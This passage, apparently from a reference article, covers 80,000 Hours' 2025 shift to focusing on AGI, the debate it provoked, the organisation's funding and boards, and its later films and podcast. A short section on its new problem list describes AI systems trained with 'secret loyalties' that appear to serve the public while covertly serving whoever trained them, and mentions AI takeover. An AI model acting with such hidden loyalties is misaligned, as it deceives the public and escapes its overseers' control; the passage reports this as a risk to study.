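Other forecasters expect AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) at 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute uses a much stricter definition than Bowerman's, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could match half of skilled adults at many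 tasks years before it met that standard. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Still, the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 15 to 20 years.

The 2026 forecasts are compatible with the weak claim that AGI by 2030 is plausible. They give less support to a stronger reading of the announcement, that AGI would probably arrive by then.

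### Why timelines do not settle the strategy

A later date for AGI weakens the case for the new strategy by making it less urgent for 80,000 Hours to drop its other work, but strengthens it by giving the people it sends into AI safety more time to be useful. Someone who discovered 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and took the average two years to change careers would start a new job in spring 2027. She would have less than four years to contribute if AGI arrived at the end of 2030, and less than nine if it arrived at the end of 2035.

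AGI's expected arrival date is also weak evidence of how dangerous it will be. Zach Groff, who works on AI full-time and shares 80,000 Hours' best guess that AI is the most pressing problem, thought it unclear whether the case for an existential risk had become stronger or weaker. He suggested that AGI might arrive sooner than people used to expect but then improve more gradually, which could give people more time to respond. He also worried that putting AI first might require "fanatical" reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' web programme, replied that the risks were high enough to justify the priority without such reasoning, though the case might depend on caring to some extent about future beings.

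Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, accepted that AI was a central danger but saw no credible way to make AGI go well. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop AGI, and thought it had done a lot of harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies. His objection concerns what people should do about AGI, so it would apply even if everyone agreed that AGI was five years away. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to give it up. She added that working out how a long pause could happen would fit within the new strategy.

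Someone can believe that AGI will arrive by 2030, that it is extremely dangerous and that more people should work on safety, and still think that 80,000 Hours should give advice about many problems rather than narrow its focus. One commenter on the Forum argued that effective altruism needs at least one organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do this because its experience and reputation make it the natural choice.

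Another participant used a parallel argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that 80,000 Hours should focus on AI. The movement also needs a strong organisation for careers in AI safety soon, they argued, and 80,000 Hours already has the staff and can meet that need faster than anyone else. If both arguments are sound, the answer depends on which gap would do more damage over the next few years and which one others could fill more easily. 80,000 Hours thought the gap in AI was more urgent. It gave much less evidence that others could fill the gap it was leaving, and the strongest objections to the change were about that gap.

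### A trusted adviser on many causes

A commenter who posts as Rockwell was excited about the new focus but wanted the old organisation to survive as well, because smaller projects could not quickly replace the improved advice, trust and high search rankings that 80,000 Hours had built up over 13 years. Rockwell also thought short timelines made some other fields more important, because a world close to AGI would need people who already had years of experience preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

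Fenwick replied that work on nuclear and biological risks was still in scope if it mattered for a world with advanced AI. The career guide and the articles on other problems would stay online, and people who doubted that AI would soon have a large impact could keep using them. He thought the website did not convey how urgent the staff considered AI, and that they needed to correct this to be honest with readers.

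Old articles become less useful as jobs and evidence change, and readers cannot ask them questions. University groups expected this to affect them soon. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group always asked people who had finished its introductory course to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers had already become uncomfortable doing this because of 80,000 Hours' emphasis on AI, and expected to stop. Another organiser said the calls were a good incentive, and that even filling in the application helped students think about their careers.

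Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that groups give students a choice of advisers and explain what the groups thought 80,000 Hours might overlook. This is reasonable, but students who haven't yet chosen a problem must then compare advisers before getting any advice.

### A separate brand

Several people suggested that 80,000 Hours keep its name for general advice and create a new brand for AI. Håkon Harnes thought this would protect its reputation if AI turned out to be impressive but not transformative. It would also avoid confusing visitors who found old articles about many causes next to new ones about AI.

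Koehler said the staff were still considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but not a separate organisation. She leaned slightly towards changing the existing site, because a new one would take a lot of work and need time to find an audience. She also thought that an organisation committed to recommending the most important problems should say on its main site what it thought they were. She accepted that slow AI progress might damage the organisation's reputation, which would reduce its impact, but thought that slow progress would be good news for the world.

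A French effective altruist cited his own experience in arguing that 80,000 Hours should keep its broad brand. He had found the site while searching for ways to do good through work, and he was sure he would have skipped one about AI or existential risk. He later made AI the largest part of his donations and managed the French translation of the career guide. 80,000 Hours replied that it planned to keep presenting itself as an adviser on high-impact careers in general, while making its focus on AGI much clearer.

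Someone else objected that if people still thought of 80,000 Hours as the organisation for all high-impact careers, they might assume it was taking care of global health. A clear change of brand would show founders and donors that there was room for a new organisation. Keeping the general brand helps 80,000 Hours reach readers like the French donor, but it also hinders the organisations it hopes will replace it.

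### Fewer people in other fields

Groff pointed to the EA Survey, in which about 30% of self-described effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. For most of them, that cause was not existential risk. 80,000 Hours might therefore lose people who would have gone into global health or animal welfare, and some who would have come for those causes and later moved to AI.

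Even judged only by how many readers move into AI work, the new focus could help or hurt. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 readers used to make that move, and the new focus drives away 300 of the 1,000. If those who leave and those who stay are equally likely to choose AI, only 35 of the remaining 700 would do so. The share would have to rise from 5% to just over 7% to get back to 50. A clearer and more urgent message might well achieve that, especially if the people who leave were the least likely to work on AI anyway. Other fields would still lose whatever those 300 would have contributed.

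80,000 Hours acknowledged this drawback. Koehler thought the audience might shrink, but hoped to gain older readers and people who respond to urgency. Her colleague Chana Messinger, who had recently joined from the Centre for Effective Altruism, called the loss of newcomers to the movement "definitely a hit" but worth it overall. Koehler later guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into effective altruism as a result. She had already dropped an update to the 80,000 Hours article on building the movement so that she could work on AGI.

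### Little consultation and a cold tone

Nick Laing, who commented on the announcement, found it upbeat and tone-deaf, with almost no recognition that the change would hurt people who worked on global health or animals. He also said it left out some of the most obvious costs, such as fewer people entering the movement. Bowerman apologised and said he wished he had done more to soften the blow. Koehler, who had reviewed the post, had focused on making it clear and short, and wished she had also shown more of the thought behind it. Another reader found the tone clear and sober, and a third, who had worried that large organisations would react to AI too slowly, was very happy with the decision.

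A newcomer to the movement complained that there had been no warning or public consultation. She would have liked other advisers to have time to prepare, and groups to know whether the URLs of articles in their courses would change. Someone replied that 80,000 Hours is independent, the movement is not a democracy, and notice would have done little except reduce the shock.

There was a stronger case for giving notice of the change than for consulting effective altruists about it, since a vote would have been a poor way to decide how 80,000 Hours should use its staff. Messinger wrote that the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year, so a few months' notice would have had few drawbacks. University groups could have found other advisers, and those advisers could have started raising money. Fenwick said one reason for announcing the strategy publicly was to help others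 coordinate, which would have been easier before the change than after it.

### Whether the post only stated what was already true

Some people welcomed the announcement as a more honest description of what 80,000 Hours already did. One commenter said the change codified a long-standing practice, in which the movement's institutions steered people towards AI while introducing them to a range of causes. Neel Nanda thought it far better for 80,000 Hours to be open about where its advice led than to give "the mere appearance of openness". Readers could then decide whether they wanted that advice.

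This is largely true of headhunting and one-to-one advice, which already concentrated on AI. It is much less true of the articles and the podcast. The podcast mostly covered other subjects in 2024, and 80,000 Hours planned to double its share of AI episodes.

Another participant, Jason, noted that an adviser can have strong opinions and still help people act on their own. A therapist doesn't mislead clients by keeping some of her views to herself. 80,000 Hours had never been that neutral, but he thought it was moving from making decisions together with the people it advised towards recruiting them for the jobs it considered best. Being honest about recruiting is an improvement only for someone who thinks 80,000 Hours should be doing it.

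### Whether the comparison of causes is finished

Matt Reardon later made the sharpest version of the criticism in *the soul of ea is in trouble*. He saw 80,000 Hours' careful comparison of problems as the core of effective altruism, and read the new strategy as a claim that "the analysis is done" and that 80,000 Hours would now only work out what to do within AI.

Reardon did not accept honesty as a full defence. He argued that if the aim was always to do the most good, rather than to produce AI safety workers, the process of comparing causes was valuable in itself. Someone might find that her skills and commitment made animal welfare the better choice for her, or she might find a mistake in the case for AI. He also feared that people would lose sight of their original goal. An organisation might play down existential risk to attract talented staff and gain influence, intending to use that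 influence later for what it really cares about, and then never do so. He did not think AI safety had reached a crisis, and he agreed that broad alliances were useful.

Koehler answered that the analysis was not finished. She said that an organisation always needs a measurable aim that stands in for doing good. For 80,000 Hours that used to be career changes in general, and now it was helping people to make AGI go well. She said Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including AI-assisted coups, the rights and welfare of digital minds, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Her own team wanted visitors to the website to learn about AI's potential, think in terms of impact and improve their career position. She thought trying to do all three was worthwhile, even though it would make the site more complicated and put some visitors off, because people might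 otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helped.

Her examples show that 80,000 Hours still compares problems, but only within AI. Reardon was at least as concerned about the comparison between AI and everything else, and 80,000 Hours had announced that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI. Bad news about the AI strategy could still change the staff's minds, but they would now be less likely to notice if the best opportunities in pandemic prevention or animal welfare improved.

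### Koehler's memo on effective altruism in AI work

In a personal memo for a meeting of people who coordinate the effective altruism movement, Koehler argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching the movement's ideas and encouraging readers to join the community. She said this view helped shape her team's strategy, though the memo was not an official position.

Her main reason was that nobody yet knows a reliable way to make AGI go well. People working on it need to judge for themselves what would help and change course as they learn more, particularly if progress speeds up. She thought concepts such as scope sensitivity (caring more about a problem when it affects more people or animals) would help them with questions that nobody has faced before.

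She also wanted a movement that reasons openly about right and wrong. Advanced AI could raise moral questions that people cannot answer by ordinary intuition, such as what they owe to digital minds. Because AI offers so much money, power and prestige, people need a community that rewards them for doing the right thing when it is unpopular or unprofitable.

Koehler also considered other communities. She saw the rationalists, who study how to reason better, as flexible and original but less focused on doing good. The part of AI safety outside effective altruism and rationalism was becoming more professional, which she thought left less room for explicit moral argument. A new movement devoted to AGI might suit the purpose best, but it would be hard to build in time. She conceded that effective altruism was far from perfect and had produced Sam Bankman-Fried.

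The memo is a good argument for teaching people to think about impact, but it is weaker evidence that effective altruism teaches this well. Koehler relied mostly on her own impressions, and the movement may attract people who already think this way. One commenter guessed that the concepts mainly filter and connect such people. Koehler replied that she thought the material also developed their thinking.

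### Who would fill the gap

80,000 Hours pointed readers who wanted other advice to two existing organisations. Probably Good advises on careers across many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers helps people who want careers helping animals. Barnes described a rough division of labour in which 80,000 Hours would cover existential risk, Probably Good would lean towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers would cover animals. 80,000 Hours also saw room for a new organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security where these don't overlap with AI.

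The Centre for Effective Altruism would continue to build the wider movement. Oscar Howie, chief of staff to its chief executive, confirmed that it would keep promoting the principles of effective altruism rather than a single cause, and expected to fill some of the gaps. It published a strategy for doing so eight days after the announcement.

There is little evidence that the career advisers have filled the gap. One AI safety worker, who had previously hesitated to recommend Probably Good, found its website much better on a second look. Probably Good also compiled a list of job boards for people who want to do good. Neither fact shows how many people it advised after March 2025 or whether they found useful jobs. A participant argued that career advice, unlike a central discussion forum, is not a natural monopoly, so new advisers could appear wherever there were clients and funders. That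 is true in principle, but Laing described the existing ones as "minnows" next to 80,000 Hours, and small organisations need time and money to grow.

### What would change the strategy

80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet that might not pay off, and set a "reasonably high threshold" for abandoning it. It could reconsider if, for example, it learned something new about where AI is heading or how much good it can do under the strategy. The staff planned to identify warning signs so that they could react quickly. They also planned to review their goals after 2025, though they intended the overall strategy to last longer.

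A Forum user called untanglerfish wanted 80,000 Hours to commit more firmly, by promising to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or if models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. The promise would reassure people who work on other causes that the change was reversible, and make it harder for staff to explain away disappointing evidence. But a badly chosen benchmark could force them to abandon a good strategy.

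80,000 Hours has since revised its 2030 date but kept its focus on AGI. This is consistent if the staff think a substantial chance of AGI within ten years is enough to justify the focus. But they have not published how low that chance would have to fall before they returned to advising on other problems.

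## Independence from Effective Ventures and dependence on one funder, 2025 to 2026

80,000 Hours left its parent charity, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025, twelve days after it announced its focus on AGI. It became responsible for its own finances, staff and governance but still relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its money.

The staff had considered separating 80,000 Hours from Effective Ventures at various points since about 2020. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2023) announced the decision to do so in *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*. They said they wanted a governing structure designed for 80,000 Hours, operations systems that suited its staff, and less exposure to the financial, legal and reputational risks of Effective Ventures' other projects.

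Those risks could be large. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records a loss of £8.6 million on Wytham Abbey, a conference venue that the charity bought in 2022 and sold for £6 million in November 2025. The loss did not come out of 80,000 Hours' budget, which Effective Ventures kept in a separate fund, but 80,000 Hours and the abbey belonged to the same legal body. 80,000 Hours would soon have had to leave in any case, because the trustees of Effective Ventures decided in November 2023 to turn all its projects into independent organisations. They expect to wind the charity down in 2026 or later.

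### A company and a charity

80,000 Hours now consists of two bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited runs the programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Terms of use* describes it as a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders. 80,000 Hours Foundation is a registered charity that takes donations and owns the intellectual property.

When a reader asked why it needed both a charity and a company, 80,000 Hours replied that some of its work falls outside what the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, considers clearly charitable. One example is advising someone who is considering a for-profit employer. A charity alone would have restricted this work, and a company alone would have received donations much less tax-efficiently. Now the charity can pay for the clearly charitable work and leave the rest to the company.

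The distinction matters for AI because the frontier companies are for-profit employers. The Charity Commission's *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* register entry lists three legal purposes, none of which mentions AI: giving career advice to people up to the age of 25, particularly about charities and other nonprofits; educating the public about working in that sector; and supporting research on poverty.

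A guide to jobs at AI safety nonprofits easily fits the second purpose, but a call with a 35-year-old engineer who wants to join Google DeepMind's safety team is harder to fit under any of them. 80,000 Hours did not say in its reply how much of its work the charity can pay for, or who pays for the rest.

The tax advantage may also have been incomplete at first. The Charity Commission's *Governance 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* entry lists the charity as not recognised for gift aid, which lets charities reclaim tax on gifts from individual British taxpayers. This does not affect grants from Coefficient Giving.

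### Who sits on the boards

80,000 Hours (2025) announced a separate board for each body, with one person on both.

| Member | Board | Job at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director of talent and operations at the UK government's AI Security Institute |
| Alex Lawsen | Company | Senior program associate at Open Philanthropy |
| Joshua Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute |
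| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR, which measures what AI models can do |
| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Katie Hearsum | Charity (chair) | Chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors |
| Susan Shi | Charity | General counsel at Effective Ventures, about to join the Centre for Effective Altruism |

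Lawsen managed the advising team at 80,000 Hours before he went to work for its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, where he is now a senior program officer on AI governance. He is still a director, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. The charity still has its original three trustees.

The formal link to the funder was closer before the separation. Eli Rose, one of the three trustees of Effective Ventures, worked at Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures disclosed that he had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about several of the charity's projects, which it did not name. Lawsen, by contrast, is one of five directors, works on AI governance rather than on the programme that funds 80,000 Hours, and has no seat on the charity's board.

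He is also clearly qualified, because he knows the advising programme from the inside and works in a field that 80,000 Hours wants more people to enter. But as an employee of Coefficient Giving, he has an interest on both sides when the directors discuss how to prepare for the loss of its support, or whether to adopt a strategy it might not fund. He could leave the room for those decisions, but the other directors would then lose the person who knows the funder best.

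Several other members have indirect ties. The Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of Effective Ventures in mid-2025, and Effective Ventures said it depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding. 80,000 Hours presents Hearsum's career change on its site as an example of its influence. None of the seven had a job devoted to global health or animal welfare, so the boards may be better at judging how to carry out the focus on AGI than at noticing when another problem deserves more attention.

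### Working out the funder's share

80,000 Hours reports that it had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. It lists Coefficient Giving in its top donor bracket, "over £20 million", which shows only that the funder gave more than 44% of the total.

The published grants give a better estimate. Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants from 2017 to February 2025, totalling $39.4 million. One, from May 2023, has a published value in both dollars and pounds, at a rate of about $1.26 to the pound. At that rate, the 13 grants come to £31.1 million, or 69% of all donations. The exchange rate changed over those eight years, so the table also shows two other rates.

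| Basis of the estimate | From Coefficient Giving | Share of £45 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of the donor bracket | £20 million | 44% |
| Published grants at $1.35 to the pound | £29.2 million | 65% |
| Published grants at $1.26 | £31.1 million | 69% |
| Published grants at $1.20 | £32.8 million | 73% |
| Published grants plus all unexplained donations since May 2024 | £37.8 million | 84% |
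| Everything except the least the other listed donors can have given | £40.9 million | 91% |

Double counting could make the estimates from grants too high. The $2.4 million marketing grant of October 2023 was probably not part of the $4.25 million awarded that month, but if it was, the middle estimate falls from 69% to 65%. Open Philanthropy may also have paid some grants in instalments, with part of the money still unpaid in January 2026.

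Totals based on Coefficient Giving's published grants may be too low, because some grants could be missing from the list. 80,000 Hours had received about £30.9 million by May 2024 and took in about £14.1 million more over the next 20 months. The two published grants from that period total about £7.4 million. The other £6.7 million came from other donors, unpublished Coefficient Giving grants, or late payments on older grants. At least some of it probably came from Coefficient Giving, because 80,000 Hours names it as a donor in 2026, after the last grant on the published list.

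The donor brackets provide a check that doesn't depend on exchange rates. If each donor gave the middle of their bracket, and "several anonymous donors" means four, then donors other than Coefficient Giving who gave over £25,000 contributed about £11.6 million in total. That leaves about £33 million, or 74%, for Coefficient Giving before subtracting smaller gifts. Its share since 2011 is therefore probably around three quarters.

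### What the accounts add

Effective Ventures' accounts can't settle the matter, because they give only Open Philanthropy's total payments for all projects, which were £7.1 million in the year to June 2025. They do show that much of the money for 80,000 Hours didn't come through the British charity. The 80,000 Hours fund there started that year with £6.1 million, ended it with just under £1 million, and had a recorded income of minus £18,010.

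The income is negative because Effective Ventures subtracts each project's share of central costs from it. The charity's central income that year, including those charges, came to £3.8 million. Even if 80,000 Hours had paid all of it, its fund would have received less than the October 2024 grant, which was worth about £5.2 million. Some of that grant must have arrived later or gone elsewhere, possibly to Effective Ventures' American sister charity, which jointly sponsored several projects.

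The new charity had not yet had to file accounts in May 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION*. Its accounts should eventually show how much it receives and how much it passes to the company, but they may give less detail about the funder. Effective Ventures published Open Philanthropy's total in a related-party note because one of its trustees worked at Open Philanthropy, and no trustee of the new charity works there.

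The most recent published grant was $2.7 million for marketing. Good Ventures dates it to February 2025 and says it was meant to expand the reach of the website, the newsletter and the advice service. The grant would last almost three years at the lower rate of marketing spending that 80,000 Hours planned a few months later.

### The search for other donors

80,000 Hours tried to broaden its funding. By late 2023 Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay 80% of its general budget for the nine months to June 2024, and 80,000 Hours asked other donors for the remaining $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy was also paying for marketing, which was budgeted separately. If the same split held throughout 2024, when 80,000 Hours spent about $3 million on marketing and $7.4 million on everything else, Open Philanthropy covered about 86% of its costs. This is higher than Open Philanthropy's share since 2011 because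 the longer period includes years before its first grant.

The appeal drew sceptical questions. One reader noted that staff numbers had risen by about 35% in a year, while only one of the published measures, clicks on job vacancies, had grown significantly. Bowerman replied that website growth had mostly followed marketing spending, that the advising team had lost a manager and worked on quality, and that some new staff worked on internal systems. Another reader quoted 80,000 Hours' own finding that its impact per staff member was falling. Bowerman answered that a larger team could still achieve more in total, and that growth remained well worth funding compared with similar organisations. A third reader said some evidence would make this answer more persuasive.

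Open Philanthropy was in a better position to judge. Unpublished results from its 2023 survey of people in the field, which it had shared with 80,000 Hours, suggested that 80,000 Hours had continued to influence about the same proportion of respondents. An individual considering a gift of $5,000 had to rely on a summary. Checking an organisation's impact takes about as much work for a $5,000 gift as for a $5 million one, which favours a single large funder even if nobody wants one.

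A commenter who posts as barkbellowroar asked why she should donate to 80,000 Hours at all. She thought Open Philanthropy would probably support it for years because its work served the funder's aims, and that a new career service for other causes would need the money more. Bowerman agreed that people who did not share 80,000 Hours' priorities could reasonably be less interested in donating, and recommended Probably Good.

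80,000 Hours closed the appeal in March 2024 without stating in its update how much it had raised. It wrote in its 2025 review that it was not fundraising. Its donor list names the Laidir Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn and supporters of the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden among its 2024 donors. For 2025 it names only Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' own staff and supporters of Giving What We Can. The list gives no dates for anonymous donors, so its donor base may have narrowed less than these names suggest.

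### Whether the money steered the advice

80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016 and received its first grant the following year. In his reply to barkbellowroar, Bowerman said the organisation had been interested in longtermist causes for several years before that grant. The 2014 ranking, which placed global catastrophic risks third, supports his claim. The grants could have caused the 2016 ranking only if the staff chose it in the hope of being funded. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave no sign of this when it explained the first grant, which it described as support for the effective altruism community.

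This is a good defence of the ranking, but it applies less to what happened later. In 2016 AI was one of many subjects that 80,000 Hours wrote about. By the time it decided to stop producing most other material, it had received grants for eight years and one funder was paying most of its bills. The order of events in 2016 and 2017 cannot show whether 80,000 Hours would have narrowed its work as much, or grown as large, with different donors.

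Shared ideas, including a nearly identical way of comparing problems, could explain much of the agreement between 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving without any pressure from the funder. Of the roughly 60 staff profiled on the 80,000 Hours site, four mention earlier jobs or contracts with Coefficient Giving, and about a dozen mention the Centre for Effective Altruism. This looks more like two employers hiring from the same community than a funder placing its people at 80,000 Hours.

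The funder's judgement also affects how 80,000 Hours demonstrates its success. In their 2023 appeal, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey and chose the version of the results that gave more weight to people whose careers Open Philanthropy considered more valuable. The appeal also had a section on AI safety because some donors had asked whether 80,000 Hours was a good choice for people who cared mainly about that. Those donors may not have included Open Philanthropy, so other funders might also have encouraged a focus on AI safety.

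If 80,000 Hours lost Coefficient Giving's funding over a disagreement, it would have a large sum to replace. It had 50 staff in May 2026. If each still costs about $200,000 a year and marketing costs about $2 million, it needs some $12 million a year. Coefficient Giving would provide roughly $10 million of that if it still pays about the same share as in 2024. That is about six times the rate sought in the 2023 appeal, which was $1.2 million for nine months, or $1.6 million a year.

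Coefficient Giving has far less at stake. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and $10 million is about 1% of that. Its grants to 80,000 Hours come under its programme on global catastrophic risks, so if 80,000 Hours staff decided that animal welfare was as pressing as AI, they might have to win over different grantmakers or lose much of their budget. They could work this out without anyone at Coefficient Giving threatening them.

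80,000 Hours would probably have time to adjust if it lost Open Philanthropy's funding, since Effective Ventures expected the funder to give ample warning before it stopped supporting a project. But a year's notice would be more useful for shrinking in an orderly way than for finding $10 million. 80,000 Hours has also lost at least one large early donor because of its focus on AI, so each move towards Open Philanthropy's priorities may make it harder to move away from them later.

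Funding can change which advice people hear without changing any adviser's views. Suppose two career advice organisations each have ten staff. One sincerely recommends working on AI, and the other sincerely recommends a range of causes. If a funder pays for the first to grow to 50 staff, a student becomes much more likely to hear its advice. The grants to 80,000 Hours have almost certainly had this kind of influence, because it could hardly have grown as it did without them. This is not corruption, and Coefficient Giving would presumably see it as the purpose of the grants.

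80,000 Hours has not tried to keep competitors out. A co-founder of Probably Good wrote that Bowerman and his colleagues had given "incredible" encouragement and help. This support makes it less likely that the staff want everyone to hear only about AI, though it does little to change the difference in size.

### Telling influence from agreement

The 2025 decision is weak evidence about whether its funder influenced 80,000 Hours, which might have made the same decision without any pressure. Suppose there was an 80% chance that it would focus on AGI if the funder had no influence, and a 95% chance if the funder had some. Someone who thought influence was 50% likely before seeing the decision should raise that estimate only to 54%.

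Cases where the two organisations disagreed would be more informative. If Coefficient Giving changed its view of a problem and 80,000 Hours followed within months, without new evidence or arguments of its own, that would suggest influence. If 80,000 Hours kept a recommendation its funder had dropped, and also kept its grants, that would suggest independence. Internal drafts from the year before March 2025 could show whether staff discussed how Coefficient Giving would react, and grant agreements could show whether renewal depended on the share of work devoted to AI.

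If career advisers with different funders moved towards AI at about the same time as 80,000 Hours, faster progress in AI would be the more likely explanation for its shift. Funding would look more important if only advisers funded by Coefficient Giving did so, although funders also tend to pick organisations that already agree with them.

80,000 Hours recently cut its advertising, although its funder, Coefficient Giving, had just supported that spending. This shows some independence about methods. But Coefficient Giving had no reason to want ineffective advertisements, so cutting them was a much easier test of independence than telling the funder that AI should no longer come first.

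## The programmes after the change, 2025 to 2026

In the 18 months after it announced its focus on AGI, 80,000 Hours made a film that has had more than ten million views, made an AI system the first step for people seeking career advice, and ran many more searches for employers. It has published much less about how many careers changed as a result. Most of the figures for 2026 come from its job advertisements, because in early September the latest entry in its *Organisational reviews* was the update for the second half of 2025.

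### A longer list of AI problems

The website's profile of AI risk mostly covered systems whose goals conflicted with human interests. In June 2025 the staff added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list of problems, as they explained in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). In a power grab, the people who control advanced AI use it to take and keep power over everyone else. They might train systems with "secret loyalties", so that software in government offices and the army appears to serve the public while working for whoever trained it.

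The staff thought this problem was so neglected that it might be even more important for readers to consider than a takeover by AI itself. They also thought it might look less pressing once more people had studied it. The web team wrote two other new profiles, one on catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and one on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government.

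The staff removed building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and research into global priorities from the list. They still valued this work, but had always found it hard to rank ways of tackling problems against the problems themselves. In 2014 the top two causes had been priorities research and promoting effective altruism. The staff also merged nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict.

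By late 2026 the menu on the 80,000 Hours site listed seven core problems in this order: loss of control, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Nine of the menu's 17 career paths were headed "AI-focused". Founding new organisations, which the staff had dropped from their priority paths after FTX collapsed, was back among the "other top paths".

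Fewer people came to the site in 2025. The main reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), was the cut in advertising.

### The AI in Context films

The video programme began with Chana Messinger, who runs it, and the presenter Aric Floyd. On 9 July 2025 they launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. They had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 5.1 million by the September review, 8.9 million by late December and over 10 million by May 2026, according to Koehler. A second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views by December and later won a Webby, an award for work on the internet.

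*Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos* (2025) puts the cost of the first film at about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time, and the second at about $174,000. The team thought the films did well because they told stories, looked like cinema and had a presenter who understood the subject. Each film took nine to 11 weeks to make, and writing the script was the slowest part. The team did not yet know what it wanted viewers to do after watching.

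Some viewers found the films alarmist. One critic on the EA Forum complained that the *AI 2027* film didn't make clear how much the forecast depended on its authors' intuitions and modelling choices, and that the film implied most experts agreed with the forecast. The critic cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. Matt Reardon, who had also criticised the new strategy, objected that the film did not make an argument. A story may hold an audience for longer than a discussion of the evidence would, but viewers who remember only the story have little to help them judge whether it is plausible.

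### What an hour of viewing is worth

Vasco Grilo, a reader of the 2025 review, divided 80,000 Hours' total costs by the hours people spent with its content, and calculated a cost per hour of $14.9 in 2022 and $18.0 in 2024. The costs include advising, headhunting and the job board, but the hours do not, so the cost per hour could rise even if those programmes helped more people into good jobs for the same money.

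The cost per hour can also fall without anyone changing jobs. By December 2025 people had watched the two films for about 1.8 million hours, three times the total for all of 80,000 Hours' content in 2024. If the organisation's costs and all other engagement had stayed at their 2024 levels, adding the films' hours would have cut the cost per hour from $18 to about $4.30.

Video viewers are less likely than website readers to belong to 80,000 Hours' intended audience and are probably less attentive, but more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. The video team guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a 300th of an hour on the website. The table applies those weights to the team's own costs per hour and to the $18 figure.

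| Value of a video hour | *AI 2027* film | "MechaHitler" film | 80,000 Hours as a whole, with both films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an hour on the website | $0.11 | $0.39 | $4.30 |
| One third | $0.33 | $1.17 | $8.80 |
| One 300th | $33 | $117 | $17.70 |

With the lowest weight, the films barely change the overall figure. The team thought they were worthwhile even then, because 80,000 Hours pays at least as much for an hour of comparable quality in other programmes. But the range spans a factor of 100, and counting more views would not narrow it.

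A commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was evaluating the films for. The team replied that it had no final measure yet and that its biggest open question was how much impact it was having.

Outsiders have tried to make better estimates of the value of AI safety videos. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025) multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience, how well the message came across and how much they themselves agreed with it, then divided by the cost. One video maker put his own viewing and cost figures into their formula and got 389 for his short videos instead of 18. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply, objected that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is for people to act. Asking a sample of viewers about their jobs two years later would give better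 evidence, since a change of career has taken about that long on average.

### More podcast episodes, mostly about AI

Michelle Hutchinson moved from running the advising team to running the podcast in 2025, which let Rob Wiblin concentrate on hosting. The podcast had two hosts then and four by August 2026, and its staff now call themselves the "studio team". They released 26 episodes between January and early June 2026, a pace of about 60 a year, up from 45 interviews in 2024 but well short of the three a week they had considered.

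In September 2025 the podcast's tagline still advertised conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", but by June 2026 the podcast had a new one about artificial intelligence.

*Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025) gives some evidence of the podcast's influence besides listening time. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of people interested in catastrophic risks, 45% of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. But the podcast covered many subjects then, so the result is weak evidence of how well one devoted mainly to AI will recruit.

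Several regular listeners doubted that it would. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another thought it had become a niche podcast for people who already considered AI very important, and could not imagine it getting anyone else interested in the subject. Others wanted more guests who disagreed with the usual view, such as the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun.

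Wiblin replied that he too had begun to worry that the podcast was narrow and repetitive. He did not expect it to interest the Forum's readers as much as it used to, because its aim had changed. The team wants to help people who already make important decisions about AI, as well as people choosing a career. If an official handled a new law better after hearing an interview, that would count as a success, but it would be even harder to detect than a career change.

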